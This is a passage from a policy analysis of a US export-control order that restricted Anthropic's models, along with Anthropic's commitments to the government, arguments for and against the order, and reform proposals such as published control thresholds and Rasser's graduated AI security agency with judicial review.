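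Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. It said it would give the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before release. It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on malicious users with them before publication. It also promised staff for joint research and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.

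These promises resemble several duties proposed for developers, and the government obtained them in less than three weeks. But Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide or how quickly it would report a jailbreak. It also did not promise the public any new information about its models. The public knows the terms only from Anthropic's announcement and letters that reporters saw.

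The public terms also don't make clear how much Anthropic will do that it wasn't doing already, and Mazzucato and Rodrik would want to know what changed because of the deal. Anthropic said the list combined new proposals with existing work, and it had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years.

None of the terms depended on what Anthropic had gained from chip controls. The government wanted safeguards because it thought the models were dangerous, and it could get them because Anthropic needed its models back. The case shows that export controls can force a developer to accept duties, but it doesn't help establish that a developer owes those duties because export controls protect it.

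### The case for acting

The strongest defense of the order is that officials believed the danger was urgent. A government that waits for proof may act too late, because it can't take back information a hostile user has already obtained. Hoefer considers this a serious argument for restricting a dangerous capability even when it isn't certain that the model gives attackers anything new.

Export controls were a strained fit, but the government's other legal options were weaker. The Harvard essay considers emergency economic powers, which cover more kinds of transactions but exempt "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. Another emergency order, on communications technology, mainly concerns imports.

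Former Biden official Chris McGuire gave the administration some credit in an interview with Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. He said it had recognized that powerful models needed regulation and that designing good rules was very difficult, which he saw as another reason to want a bigger lead over China. But he called the government's approach ad hoc and warned that other developers would now wonder if they were next.

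The lack of a suitable law is a better excuse for one emergency order than for a lasting policy. By October, officials had known for four months that they lacked a clear procedure, but Michael was still presenting export controls as the way to deal with uncooperative companies.

### The case against

Critics suspected politics had influenced the decision. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Michael had called Amodei "a liar", according to Rasser. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the order was motivated by "objective national security concerns or something else", CyberScoop reported.

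The evidence of political motives is circumstantial. The government lifted the order fairly quickly and also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so it was not worried only about Anthropic. But the request to OpenAI came before launch, while the order to Anthropic shut down a product people were already using. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether the companies were treated differently because of the risks or because of their relationships with officials.

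The order also worried foreign customers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying too much on certain models, adding, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Some European lawmakers called American control over access a "kill switch". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some uses. But he thought the United States was too far ahead in chips and data centers for this to deter the Trump administration.

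William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on products such as satellites and encryption have in the past encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He also thinks that loose controls are dangerous and that no technical fix is permanent, so he sees no clearly right answer.

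If enough foreign customers switched to Chinese models, controls on American models would undo some of the commercial advantage that chip controls give American developers. So far, the evidence consists of worried statements rather than figures on lost customers. But many programmers already use Chinese models, and Washington can't switch off a copy of an open-weight model that a company has downloaded.

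### Published thresholds

The simplest reform would be for BIS to publish its criteria for controlling models. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing category for newly controlled items that don't yet have a permanent place on the export list. BIS could use that category to describe the capabilities that concern it, and all developers would face the same limits.

BIS would first have to choose between two tests that Hoefer describes. Under an incremental-risk test, it would restrict a model only if the model gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Under a capability test, it would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if many other models had it.

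If Anthropic's account is accurate, the June finding would fail the incremental-risk test, because weaker models could do the same things. A capability test might cover Fable 5, but then it should also cover GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says found the same vulnerabilities. BIS can't recall a Chinese model, so restricting only the American ones would do little to stop attackers. The incremental-risk test therefore makes more sense, but it requires officials to know what every other leading model can do, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have enough expertise.

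Anthropic has proposed a scale that could help. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft it. The criteria are sensible, but these companies would be writing the standard the government uses to judge their own products. CAISI should at least set the scores that trigger a restriction.

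### Rasser's graduated system

Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency with CAISI as its technical base. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish a written finding, or at least an unclassified version, within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the agency's decisions.

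The remedy would depend on the danger:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and better records of use |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and involvement of other agencies |

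The June flaw belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by Sacks's. Rasser's system would require someone other than the two parties to investigate that disagreement and explain the answer, though it wouldn't end the disagreement. Anthropic eventually got its models back after a fix and a promise of closer cooperation, which suggests that a milder remedy might have been enough from the start.

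The system's main advantage is that the agency could leave most customers with access while it investigated. It would not necessarily be faster, since a 72-hour review followed by a 30-day temporary order could last 33 days, nearly twice as long as the June restrictions. The 72-hour review could also be a weakness if attackers were already using a model. Congress could address this by letting the agency restrict the dangerous function immediately and requiring it to confirm the threat within three days.

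Rasser argues that such an agency would be less open to capture by industry than the current process, in which a private report from a competitor, Amazon, to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown. Amazon is an odd example because it had also invested in Anthropic, but his main point holds, since a company shouldn't be able to trigger a worldwide shutdown through a private conversation, whatever its motive. He would reduce the risk of capture by having several independent evaluators compete for the work and by funding the agency from the federal budget instead of industry fees.

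The agency would need far more money than CAISI has. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites a proposal for $100 million a year, a small cost compared with the value of the products the agency would regulate.

A right of appeal would help only if courts acted quickly. Legion sued 11 days after the order was issued, and the government lifted the order seven days later. An ordinary lawsuit would have taken much longer. Congress could require a judge to hear a challenge within a few days and let the government present classified evidence in private.

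Even a well-designed agency might not prevent another June order. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) warn that the administration could ignore a new AI law if it kept its freedom to use export controls. They want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of the law. This seems essential because officials in a hurry will usually choose the procedure with the fewest requirements.

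Passing the Remote Access Security Act on its own could make the problem worse. The power it would give BIS might cover AI models as well as chips, which could remove the best legal objection to the June order. Congress could avoid this by limiting the bill to chips, or by requiring published criteria and a written finding before BIS restricts access to a model.
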